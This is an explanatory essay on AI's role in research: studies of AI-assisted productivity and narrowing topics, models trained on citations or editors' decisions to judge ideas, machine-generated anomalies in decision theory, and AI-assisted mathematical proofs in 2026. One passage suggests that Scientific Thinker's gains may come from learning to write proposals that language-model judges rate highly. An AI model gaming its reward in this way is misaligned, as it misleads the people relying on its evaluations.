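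A larger study, by Hao and colleagues, covers 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5 per cent narrower. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. Scientists who were already productive may have been more likely to take up AI, so the study doesn't establish that AI tripled anyone's output. The narrower range of topics is still a concern for the economists' view, because scientists who use AI mainly where data are plentiful may choose questions to fit the data they have.

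AI could relieve some of this pressure by refereeing and summarising papers, much as proof checkers already verify formal proofs, but it would not give scientists more time to read.

### Where future experts would get their judgement

People usually acquire scientific judgement by doing the sort of work that AI is making cheap. Edwin Dunkin, for example, began his career in astronomy with routine calculation. A student today might search the literature, write the code, run the analysis and find out after several months that the idea was bad. If a machine does that work in an afternoon, the professor gets the result sooner, but the student may not learn why the idea was bad.

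The market may not correct this. A laboratory pays much of the cost of training a student, while whoever employs her fifteen years later gets most of the benefit. Until now the laboratory has received useful work in return. If AI does that work for less, the laboratory has less reason to take her on, even if everyone agrees that experts with good judgement will be scarce and well paid. The student or a government could pay for the training instead, but neither would happen automatically.

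There is little evidence that this has begun. Agrawal and colleagues cite American payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers, while experienced workers kept their jobs. Other economists reply that vacancies in these occupations began to fall in early 2022, before generative AI was widely available, and blame rising interest rates. Neither side studied research students specifically.

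Acemoglu and two colleagues have modelled a worse outcome, which they call knowledge collapse. In their model, people who work things out for themselves also add to what everyone knows. If AI's advice is so good that people stop making the effort, common knowledge shrinks until nobody knows enough to make much sense of anything. The result depends on people sharply reducing their effort when good advice becomes available, and on AI not replenishing the common knowledge. Calculators took over only the arithmetic in mathematics, and they didn't have this effect.

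Agrawal and colleagues ask how universities can teach students to use AI without undermining the judgement that is supposed to keep people involved. Students could do some work without AI, as schools still teach arithmetic, though someone must pay for work that a machine could do faster. The decision is harder because the paper's assumption that judgement will be hard for AI covers only ten years. A doctorate and the junior posts that follow it take about that long, so a student who started in 2026 would be ready to run a laboratory at about the time the assumption ends.

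## Whether judgement about ideas can be learned from data

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. They can recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how, and he thought scientists recognise good problems in a similar way. Programmers struggle to write rules for tasks that people can't explain, an obstacle the economist David Autor called Polanyi's paradox. He expected machines to get round it by learning from examples. Computers now recognise faces very well, although nobody has written down the rules for doing so.

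A machine learning to judge research ideas would use past work and its outcomes as examples. This might give it research taste, but it would not settle who should choose which ideas to pursue.

### Predicting which papers a field will cite

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to build their training examples. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from a set of 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had received many more citations. They showed a language model both titles and abstracts, let it reason in writing, and rewarded it for picking the more cited paper. They called the trained model Scientific Judge.

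Scientific Judge was tested on 1,000 other pairs of papers. It was asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent without that training. This lead of 11 pairs is too small to establish that Scientific Judge is better, but it performed about as well as a leading commercial model.

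A model might do well on old papers because it has been exposed to text about the famous ones. So Tong and colleagues also tested theirs on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It scored 83.1 per cent, up from 71.7 before training. The model also predicted which papers got higher marks from referees at a machine-learning conference. A version trained only on computer science improved at judging physics and mathematics. Training still helped by at least 8 points when both papers had links to the same professor, so the gain did not come only from favouring famous laboratories.

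These are good results, but the task is easier than the one a scientist faces. Every pair had a clear winner, whereas a chemist choosing among three promising molecules has a closer decision to make. More importantly, an abstract describes finished work and usually gives the results, so someone who reads that a new method beat all its rivals is no longer judging the idea in advance.

Tong and colleagues then used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Scientific Thinker read a highly cited paper and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared each idea with all the others, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three commercial models then voted on whether the trained model's ideas had more potential than those of the same model before training. Scientific Thinker won 81.5 per cent of 200 contests.

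But a version trained with a judge that had never seen the citation data won 73 per cent. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore came from something other than citations, perhaps from learning to write the kind of proposal that language models rate highly. Language models provided both the rewards and the final scores, and nobody carried out any of the ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

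### Predicting where an idea will appear

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations because they take years to build up and depend partly on the journal's prestige. They trained models on editors' decisions instead. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results or authors' names. The models had to predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. The researchers used about 2,100 to 5,600 training examples for each of eight social sciences and tested the models on articles published after June 2025.

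In management research, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers, to judge the same 120 pitches.

| Who judged the pitches | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading general models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors, average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on past publications | 59.2% |

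The editors' vote drew on only about three ratings per pitch, and the figure leaves out 31 pitches on which they tied. They agreed on the exact tier only slightly more often than chance, and their confidence had no clear relation to whether they were right. The trained models did better on this too. Across the eight fields, they correctly judged 94.6 per cent of the tenth of pitches they were surest of.

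Two of the results fit Polanyi's view of expertise. The eleven general models had written criteria from experts but still did little better than guessing. Gong and colleagues also trained one model to reason its way to an answer. It scored 40.3 per cent, while every model that learned directly from labelled examples scored at least 55 per cent.

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026) sorts research tasks by how far people can put them into rules and how much unspoken knowledge they need, and argues that AI agents struggle with unspoken knowledge of a field. That may well be true of agents that work from written instructions, like the system Zhang describes, but it doesn't follow for a model trained on thousands of past decisions.

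The table understates how well the general models judge ideas. They graded the pitches too generously, but could evidently rank them fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest one. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for a model trained on the journal data.

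It is also unclear what the trained models learned. Some journals publish more on certain subjects, so a model could learn to associate a pitch's topic with a journal tier. Gong and colleagues think surface clues can't explain the results because the same models scored near chance before training, but the models could have learned these associations during training. When the researchers tested management-trained models on the other seven fields, the best averaged only 37.9 per cent. Much of what it had learned was apparently specific to management, though a management editor's judgement might also be specific to that field.

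### What machine-written economics papers lack

Ning Li, who co-wrote the journal study, then used two models of this kind in *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) to investigate why AI-written economics papers compare badly with human ones. Li examined 912 papers that AI systems had written from start to finish for the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, and 41 human papers from two leading journals. In the project's own tournament, with a language model as judge, the human papers won 82.9 per cent of their matches.

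Li found that ideas account for 71 per cent of the gap between human and AI papers, and execution for 29 per cent. To score ideas, Li had a program summarise each paper's question and approach in a paragraph, from which the two trained models estimated the chance that the paper belonged in the top tier. The average was 47.1 per cent for human papers and 16.5 per cent for AI papers. To score execution, Li had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mark each full paper out of 5 on matters such as data quality and statistical method. Human papers averaged 4.38 and AI papers 3.84.

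A gap in percentages and a gap in marks are not comparable, so Li divided each by the typical spread of the scores. This gives a measure called Cohen's *d*, which was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. The share for ideas is then

2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) = 0.71.

Better ideas would not necessarily close 71 per cent of the gap. More random error in the execution marks would have widened their spread, reduced *d* for execution and raised the share for ideas, even with the same papers. The idea score also favours the human papers to some extent, since they came from journals that the models had learned to rate highly. Thirty-two of the 41 human papers came from a journal that the models' instructions place in the second tier, yet one of the two models put 73 per cent of the human papers in the first. A paper's rank in the tournament also followed its execution score more closely than its idea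 score, which is surprising if ideas are the bottleneck.

Some of Li's simpler counts are more convincing. Seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both scores. The two scores were nearly unrelated, so about a quarter of human papers would be expected to do so. The AI papers were also very alike. 74 per cent of them used difference-in-differences, which compares how things changed in a place that adopted a policy with how they changed in a place that didn't, while 24 per cent of the human papers used it. But the Zurich system's designers had steered it towards this method by having it look for policy changes to study.

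Researchers often start before they have a question, for example with a feeling that something about the usual approach is wrong. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, built a benchmark for this stage with 13 vague prompts in each of four fields, including cancer prognosis and extreme weather. Some of the prompts don't mention the field. In one, the speaker describes luggage that wouldn't fit until somebody rearranged it, and wonders whether the problem lies in the things themselves. The user answers two rounds of questions from Yu and Qiu's system, which then lists the assumptions behind the topic, picks one that would be feasible and novel to abandon, and writes a research proposal around doing so.

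Two language models scored the proposals out of 5. On average, the system's proposals scored higher than those from a single prompt to a language model for novelty (4.25 against 3.67) and impact (4.40 against 3.81), but lower for feasibility (3.09 against 3.44). Two professors also scored 26 of the proposals, and the language models' scores agreed moderately well with theirs.

The higher novelty mark is weaker evidence than it looks, because the marking instructions define novelty partly as breaking assumptions, which is what Yu and Qiu built the system to do. Another language model wrote the first drafts of the vague prompts, which people then revised, so the prompts may not resemble the half-formed hunches that Polanyi had in mind. The results do show that a system can turn a remark about luggage into a proposal that two other models rate as original, but it is unknown whether any of the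 proposals would work.

### Searching for cases where a theory fails

A program can also look for questions without learning what editors or readers like. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) followed the example of the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 found a pair of choices that expected utility theory cannot explain. Under this theory, people multiply the value they give each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

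Allais's first choice is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. His second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second. Write *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the values of the two prizes, and let nothing have a value of 0. The first choice then implies

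*u*(1) > 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.10 *u*(5), so 0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5).

The second implies 0.10 *u*(5) > 0.11 *u*(1), which is the opposite. No values satisfy both, so two choices are enough to contradict the theory. The example helped lead psychologists and economists to new theories of how people treat risk.

Allais found his example by intuition. Mullainathan and Rambachan replaced the intuition with a neural network, which they trained to predict how often people choose each of two lotteries. The data came from nearly 10,000 pairs of lotteries that other researchers had presented to thousands of paid online workers. The network predicted people's choices better than expected utility theory did, but nobody could tell from its 2,273 numerical settings which patterns its predictions relied on.

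They then set up a game between two programs. The first proposes a few choices, along with the network's predictions of what people will do. The second looks for values of the prizes that would make those predictions consistent with expected utility theory. The first program adjusts its proposals to make the second's best attempt fit as badly as possible. If no values fit, the proposed choices are an anomaly. Another procedure starts with one choice and alters it in ways that shouldn't matter under the theory but do change the network's prediction.

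For lotteries with two possible prizes, the search produced 881 anomalies. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would pick the plainly worse lottery, a mistake people often made in the data. The remaining 128 fell into three groups. One group includes the common ratio effect, another contradiction that goes back to Allais. As far as Mullainathan and Rambachan know, nobody had described the other two groups before.

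The table gives an example from one of the new groups. The example comes from a trial run in which the researchers replaced the network with a simulated person who misjudges probabilities in the way psychologists have described. The same group appeared again in the real data.

| | Lottery 0 | Lottery 1 | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | $6.71 (22%) or $8.98 (78%) | $7.17 for certain | Lottery 1 |
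| Second choice | $6.71 (49%) or $8.98 (51%) | $7.17 (45%) or $8.04 (55%) | Lottery 0 |

Between the first choice and the second, lottery 0 gets worse and lottery 1 gets better, yet the person switches from lottery 1 to lottery 0. A likely reason is that lottery 1 has lost the appeal of being certain.

Mullainathan and Rambachan put 60 of the machine-made anomalies to about 1,050 people, who were paid real money according to their choices. In the group that contains the common ratio effect, 11.4 per cent of answers violated the theory, compared with 8.5 per cent for the group in the table and 7.2 per cent for lotteries with three prizes. The Allais paradox itself appears in only about 14 to 16 per cent of answers when experimenters pay real money. Careless answers could explain some of the violations, since pressing the wrong button about one time in twelve would be enough to produce roughly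 the observed rates, but the same is true of several of the classic anomalies.

### Hypotheses from mugshots

Expected utility theory makes exact predictions that a program can try to refute. Much of social science has no such theory, and Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for new hypotheses in the data alone. They studied judges in North Carolina who decide whether defendants must wait for trial in jail. A neural network that saw only the defendants' mugshots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions, but its predictions did not identify what about the faces mattered.

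So Ludwig and Mullainathan had another program generate artificial faces and alter them gradually until the predicted chance of jail went up or down. Volunteers then described what had changed. More than 30 per cent said that one face looked better groomed, according to Bocconi University. A second round yielded the description "heavy-faced". Both features helped predict the judges' decisions even after the researchers allowed for race, other demographic differences and the facial traits that psychologists already knew about.

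This is a correlation, and judges may be reacting to something that goes with grooming, such as whether the defendant was ill or drunk on arrest. Still, the program and the volunteers together produced a hypothesis that neither the researchers nor the experts they consulted had thought of.

In both projects, people did a good deal of the work.

| Step | Lottery choices | Mugshots |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject and the data | People | People |
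| Finding a pattern | Program | Program |
| Making examples that display it | Program | Program |
| Saying what the examples have in common | The economists | Volunteers |
| Choosing what to test, and testing it | People | People |
| Explaining the finding | People | People |

Language models that can describe pictures and tables could probably now take over the fourth step. In their later essay, Mullainathan and Rambachan suggest that an algorithm could in principle do everything Allais did to construct his example. But neither project tried to automate the first step. The economists already knew that expected utility theory was important enough to attack, and that jailing decisions deserved study.

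### Whether a trained judge would miss unfashionable work

The main objection to training on citations or editors' decisions is that they record what a community already rewards. Gregor Mendel's paper on inheritance in peas appeared in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored it until 1900. A model trained on the citations of 1890 would have rated the paper poorly, and that rating would have counted as correct because citations were the only standard it was trained on.

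Tong and colleagues concede that citations can miss work whose influence comes late. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit editors' preference for small advances over novel ones. Their results also show that standards shift. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on those from 2025, compared with 58.3 per cent for one trained on recent articles. The first model predicted the top tier far too often because the leading journals had become harder to get into.

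A model with the same bias as editors and referees can still make things worse for unfashionable work, because it removes the disagreement among them. Suppose an odd but excellent idea has a 10 per cent chance with any one editor, and its author tries ten journals. If the editors decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If all ten journals use the same model, the chance is still 10 per cent. Gong and colleagues found that even models trained separately agreed with one another far more often than the editors in their study did. The editors' inconsistency counts against them in the table of scores, but it gives unfashionable work more than one chance.

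Another answer is to train on benchmark results instead of popularity. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models that learn to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a public benchmark for language software. Small models trained this way did at least as well as the leading general models. An idea can score well on a benchmark even if everyone dislikes it, so this training removes part of the bias. But researchers also choose the benchmarks, and an idea about a problem that has no benchmark gets no score.

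The search for anomalies goes further because it compares a theory with what people do, regardless of anyone's opinion of the result, so it can find a contradiction that doesn't interest anyone in the field. Somebody must then decide whether the field is wrong to ignore it, and what the field has rewarded in the past is a poor guide to that decision.

### Why AI users cover fewer topics

The narrower range of topics in AI-assisted science, which also worries some economists, may look like a case of this bias. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, measured it by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They compared the spread of equal-sized samples of papers that did and didn't use AI. The AI papers were slightly less spread out overall,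 and they were also less spread out in more than 70 per cent of about two hundred subfields. Part of this small difference might come from vocabulary, since papers that mention neural networks share those words whatever their topic.

The result is weak evidence about machines' judgement of ideas, because machines mostly didn't choose the topics. The study covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025, and the most common tools in it are older methods for sorting data and recognising images. A program that sorts cells into healthy and diseased, for example, doesn't decide whether cells are studied. Researchers applied these tools to subjects with plenty of data, where the tools worked best and scientists could publish quickly. *The Thrill of Surprise*, from the University of Chicago group of Hao's co-author James Evans, likewise attributes the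 narrowing to incentives that push scientists to improve on what they already know.

An AI tool can also increase research on neglected subjects. In July 2021, biologists gained access to AlphaFold's predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins, including many that nobody had worked out in the laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins without a known structure then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with one. AlphaFold needed a data-rich field to learn from, but it made the neglected proteins easier to study. Early drug development has not shown a similar rise so far.

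So the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found comes mainly from how people use AI. That could change if laboratories start letting models trained to judge ideas pick their projects. A system rewarded for predicting citations would steer every laboratory that used it towards the same popular subjects, and scientists could no longer correct this just by choosing different tools. The closest test so far is the Zurich project, where AI systems found their own questions and three quarters of the papers used one method. But its designers had told the systems where to look, so the similarity can't be attributed to the models alone.

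## What people still did in the AI mathematics of 2025 and 2026

Models that rank research ideas learn from what editors and readers liked. Mathematics offers a firmer test because a proof is either valid or not, and AI improved greatly on this test in 2026. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted how many famous open problems from Wikipedia's list were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved a year, none with AI. In 2026, thirteen were solved, all involving AI, including three problems not yet on the list.

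The count doesn't separate the machines' work from people's. For each of six results from 2026, the table below shows who chose the problem, who supplied the strategy, whether a new concept appeared and who understood the result.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the strategy | New concept? | Who understood the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture (May) | Erdős posed it in 1946; OpenAI put it on a test list | The model | No, but a new link between fields | Nine mathematicians, who simplified the proof |
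| First Proof, second batch (June) | Mathematicians, from their own research | The AI systems | Not tested | The referees |
| Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture (July) | Keller posed it in 1939; Alpöge took it up | Unclear | No, a single example | Anyone can check it; Tao wrote an explanation |
| Elliptic-curve rank records (August to November) | Number theorists, over decades | Elkies, in 2006 | No | A computer can check the curves; the larger question is open |
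| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November) | Riemann posed it in 1859; Alpöge took it up | Alpöge at first, then mostly Claude | Too early to tell | Nobody in full yet |
| Proofs of VP ≠ VNP (November) | Valiant posed it in the 1970s; two AI companies took it up | AI systems wrote the proofs | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A longer distance within the grid gives more pairs. Because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², every point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, which makes about 8*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid turns √65 into 1. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, and it gives about 16*n* pairs. The number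 of pairs per point can grow without limit in this way, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that for any fixed power above 1, such as *n*^1.01 or *n*^1.001, the count would always stay below that power once *n* was large enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal, general-purpose model had proved him wrong. The proof showed that there is a fixed number δ above zero such that, for arbitrarily large *n*, some arrangements of *n* points have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

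The model's approach came from algebraic number theory. The grid point (*a*, *b*) can stand for the number *a* + *b*i, where i² = −1. Some primes split into two factors among these numbers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both points are √65 from the centre. Each further prime that splits doubles the choices. Erdős had in effect used more and more primes in this one number system, whereas the model kept a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, in which a single prime splits into more and more factors.

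Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, gave a shorter version of the proof that needs only one such prime, for instance 101. The proof takes points in a space with many dimensions and projects them onto a plane. A number system of size *f* gives at most *A*^*f* points and at least roughly *B*^*f* unit distances, where *A* and *B* stay the same as *f* grows. If *B* is larger than *A*, the number of unit distances is at least the number of points raised to a fixed power above 1, log *B* / log *A*. With *A* = 100 and *B* = 110, for example, the power would be 1.02. The hard part is making *B* large enough, which requires number systems whose elements don't become too sparse as the systems grow. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to find such systems.

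The model introduced no new concept, and other mathematicians had already used most of the ingredients for other purposes, but the connection was still far from obvious. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the shorter version, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow but found that "very scary" because such constructions are hard to control and often fail. Sawin explained that any fixed number system of the right kind gives the same result as Erdős's, so there is no sign that larger systems would help.

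Most people had also been trying to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had thought about it a little, wrote that disproving it never occurred to him, but most of the model's written reasoning was about looking for a counterexample. Nobody had a reason to assemble the nine experts earlier, but Melanie Matchett Wood thinks they would have found a counterexample themselves if they had met a month sooner and worked on it for as long as they later studied the AI proof.

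If Wood is right, people were missing the decision to look, which is closer to selecting a problem than to solving one. OpenAI had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the model didn't make that decision by good judgement either. Daniel Litt says that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the most productive AI systems go through whole lists and solve some fraction. A system that can try everything on a list has less need to know which questions are ready to be solved, but somebody has to write the list. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had put this one in his top ten five weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

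Gowers at first misheard the news and thought that AI had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample. To explain the relief, he suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the expert needs *k* yes-or-no hints and then *t* steps of work, someone without the hints could try every combination, so the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. Ten hints mean about a thousand combinations, and forty mean about a trillion. (The measure needs refining, as he says, because a short hint can still be very surprising.)

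Simon saw discovery as search, and this gives a rough measure of how much search a proof needs. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needed few hints: look for a counterexample, replace the numbers *a* + *b*i with something more general, and let the number systems grow. He thinks the proof of a related conjecture, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz found without AI, would have needed many more. On this account, AI did well because it knows a great deal and can spend time on unlikely ideas. But Gowers did not expect the limit to last, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

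People understood this result almost at once. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether it had taught mathematicians something new about discrete geometry. It showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than anyone had suspected, but it didn't supply the new geometric tools he would have expected from a proof of the conjecture. Wood complained that the AI paper didn't cite closely related earlier work. A human author could say they didn't know of that work, but the model had presumably trained on it.

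### Unpublished problems from working mathematicians

A company that runs its models on famous lists of problems can announce only the successes. The First Proof project deals with this by fixing the questions beforehand. Mathematicians contribute statements that came up in their own research and whose proofs they haven't published, so a model can't have seen the answers.

*First Proof* (2026) describes the first ten problems, which the organisers released in February and did not grade. Most were lemmas (intermediate steps) from larger works. The organisers say their experiment covers only "the final and most well-specified stage of math research", when people already understand the question and the framework. They consider it essential to test the earlier stages too.

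*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) turned the experiment into a formal benchmark that tested four AI systems on ten new problems. Referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They sorted the answers as a journal might, from essentially flawless, through minor and major revisions, to rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). The project evaluates correctness, exposition and attribution separately (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *From Solvers to Research*, 2026). The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

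In October, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported that a new system, Ansatz, had passed all ten problems, one of them only in part. This time a language model marked the answers instead of referees, and the problems had been public since June, so the score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, Ansatz passed two problems that every other system in the comparison had failed.

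First Proof is good evidence that AI can do a large part of mathematicians' everyday work, because nobody chose the problems for being famous or well suited to machines. It gives no evidence about the rest of that work, because a person had already noticed that each statement would be useful, worded it precisely and supplied the definitions.

### The Jacobian conjecture and a dispute about fluids

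In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns rules built from polynomials. One such rule turns the pair (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, *y* + *x*²), and the rule that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, *y* − *x*²) undoes it. The calculus test for whether a rule can be undone near a given point uses a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which is 1 everywhere in this example. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every polynomial rule whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial rule. Mathematicians widely believed that the answer was yes.

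A counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and then finding two different inputs that the rule sends to the same output, which shows that the rule can't be reversed. It is unclear how much of the idea came from Alpöge and how much from Claude. The formula doesn't explain why such an example exists, so Tao's explanation was useful.

The question of who supplied the strategy led to a bitter dispute in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems each with a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down from a smooth start, with some quantity becoming infinite. OpenAI's model proved that they can. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge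 were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied all the allegations. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which the breakdown needs no outside force.

Buckmaster credited Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the line of attack that he and Alpöge had extended using several language models, and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. So an AI proof may rest on a strategy that passed from two mathematicians to two others and their models, and perhaps from there to a company. Whether such a proof counts as "autonomous" depends on how much of that earlier work one includes.

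### Elliptic curves and permanents

The division of work is easier to see in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and number theorists look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One such point is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The straight line that touches the curve there meets it again at another such point, (129/100, 383/1000). Repeating such steps produces infinitely many. The rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate all the others in this way.

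Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. People had set the goal. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The new curves don't settle whether ranks have any limit, which is what number theorists most want to know.

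Three days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the problem P versus NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table of four numbers, with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, both have about 2.4 billion billion terms, but a computer can find the determinant in thousands of steps because the minus signs allow shortcuts. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. The new proofs, which Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

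This result rules out every method, including those nobody has thought of, which a counterexample or a record does not do. Gowers had said that a proof of that kind would worry him more than a counterexample, because he expected it to need a major new idea. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the most important result of the year in his field, at least for now. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check, so their truth is not in doubt, but two weeks is too short to tell whether they contain a concept that people will use elsewhere.

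### The Riemann hypothesis

Near a large number *t*, roughly one whole number in ln *t* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any limit. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the estimate is only about 3,100 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error grows little faster than the square root of the limit, and that for ten billion it can't exceed about 92,000. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives it as the statement that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line.

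On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his account. The work took about six weeks and started from a result OpenAI had published on 6 October. Alpöge was trying to adapt an elementary argument that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for an easier relative of the hypothesis, which concerns counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero 50 times over, there are at most 20 solutions.

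Stepanov arranged the repeats by differentiating polynomials, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute. Alpöge says he had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating the repeats with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, with about √*X* links for a sum over numbers up to *X*. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

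By Alpöge's account, he set the direction and Claude did most of the hardest stretch. He works for the company that makes Claude, though he gives the model more credit than himself. He also says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics, and that his descriptions of those parts paraphrase a summary by Claude.

Alpöge also decided when to attack the problem, a choice its fame didn't settle. He had planned since his student days to work on it decades later, but recent results convinced him that it was ready. Hardly anyone agreed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that experienced forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz adds that when somebody asked Claude for the chance of a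 proof within about forty days, it answered 0.05 per cent. At the time, Claude was separately helping to prove the theorem.

Alpöge published no paper, only a formal proof in Lean with about 17 million lines. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and checked the logic with two independently written checkers, which found no error (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A written version would run to roughly 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

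Nobody understood the whole argument for the Riemann hypothesis when the computer accepted it. The complaint about the four-colour theorem was narrower, because only the case-checking was beyond human readers.

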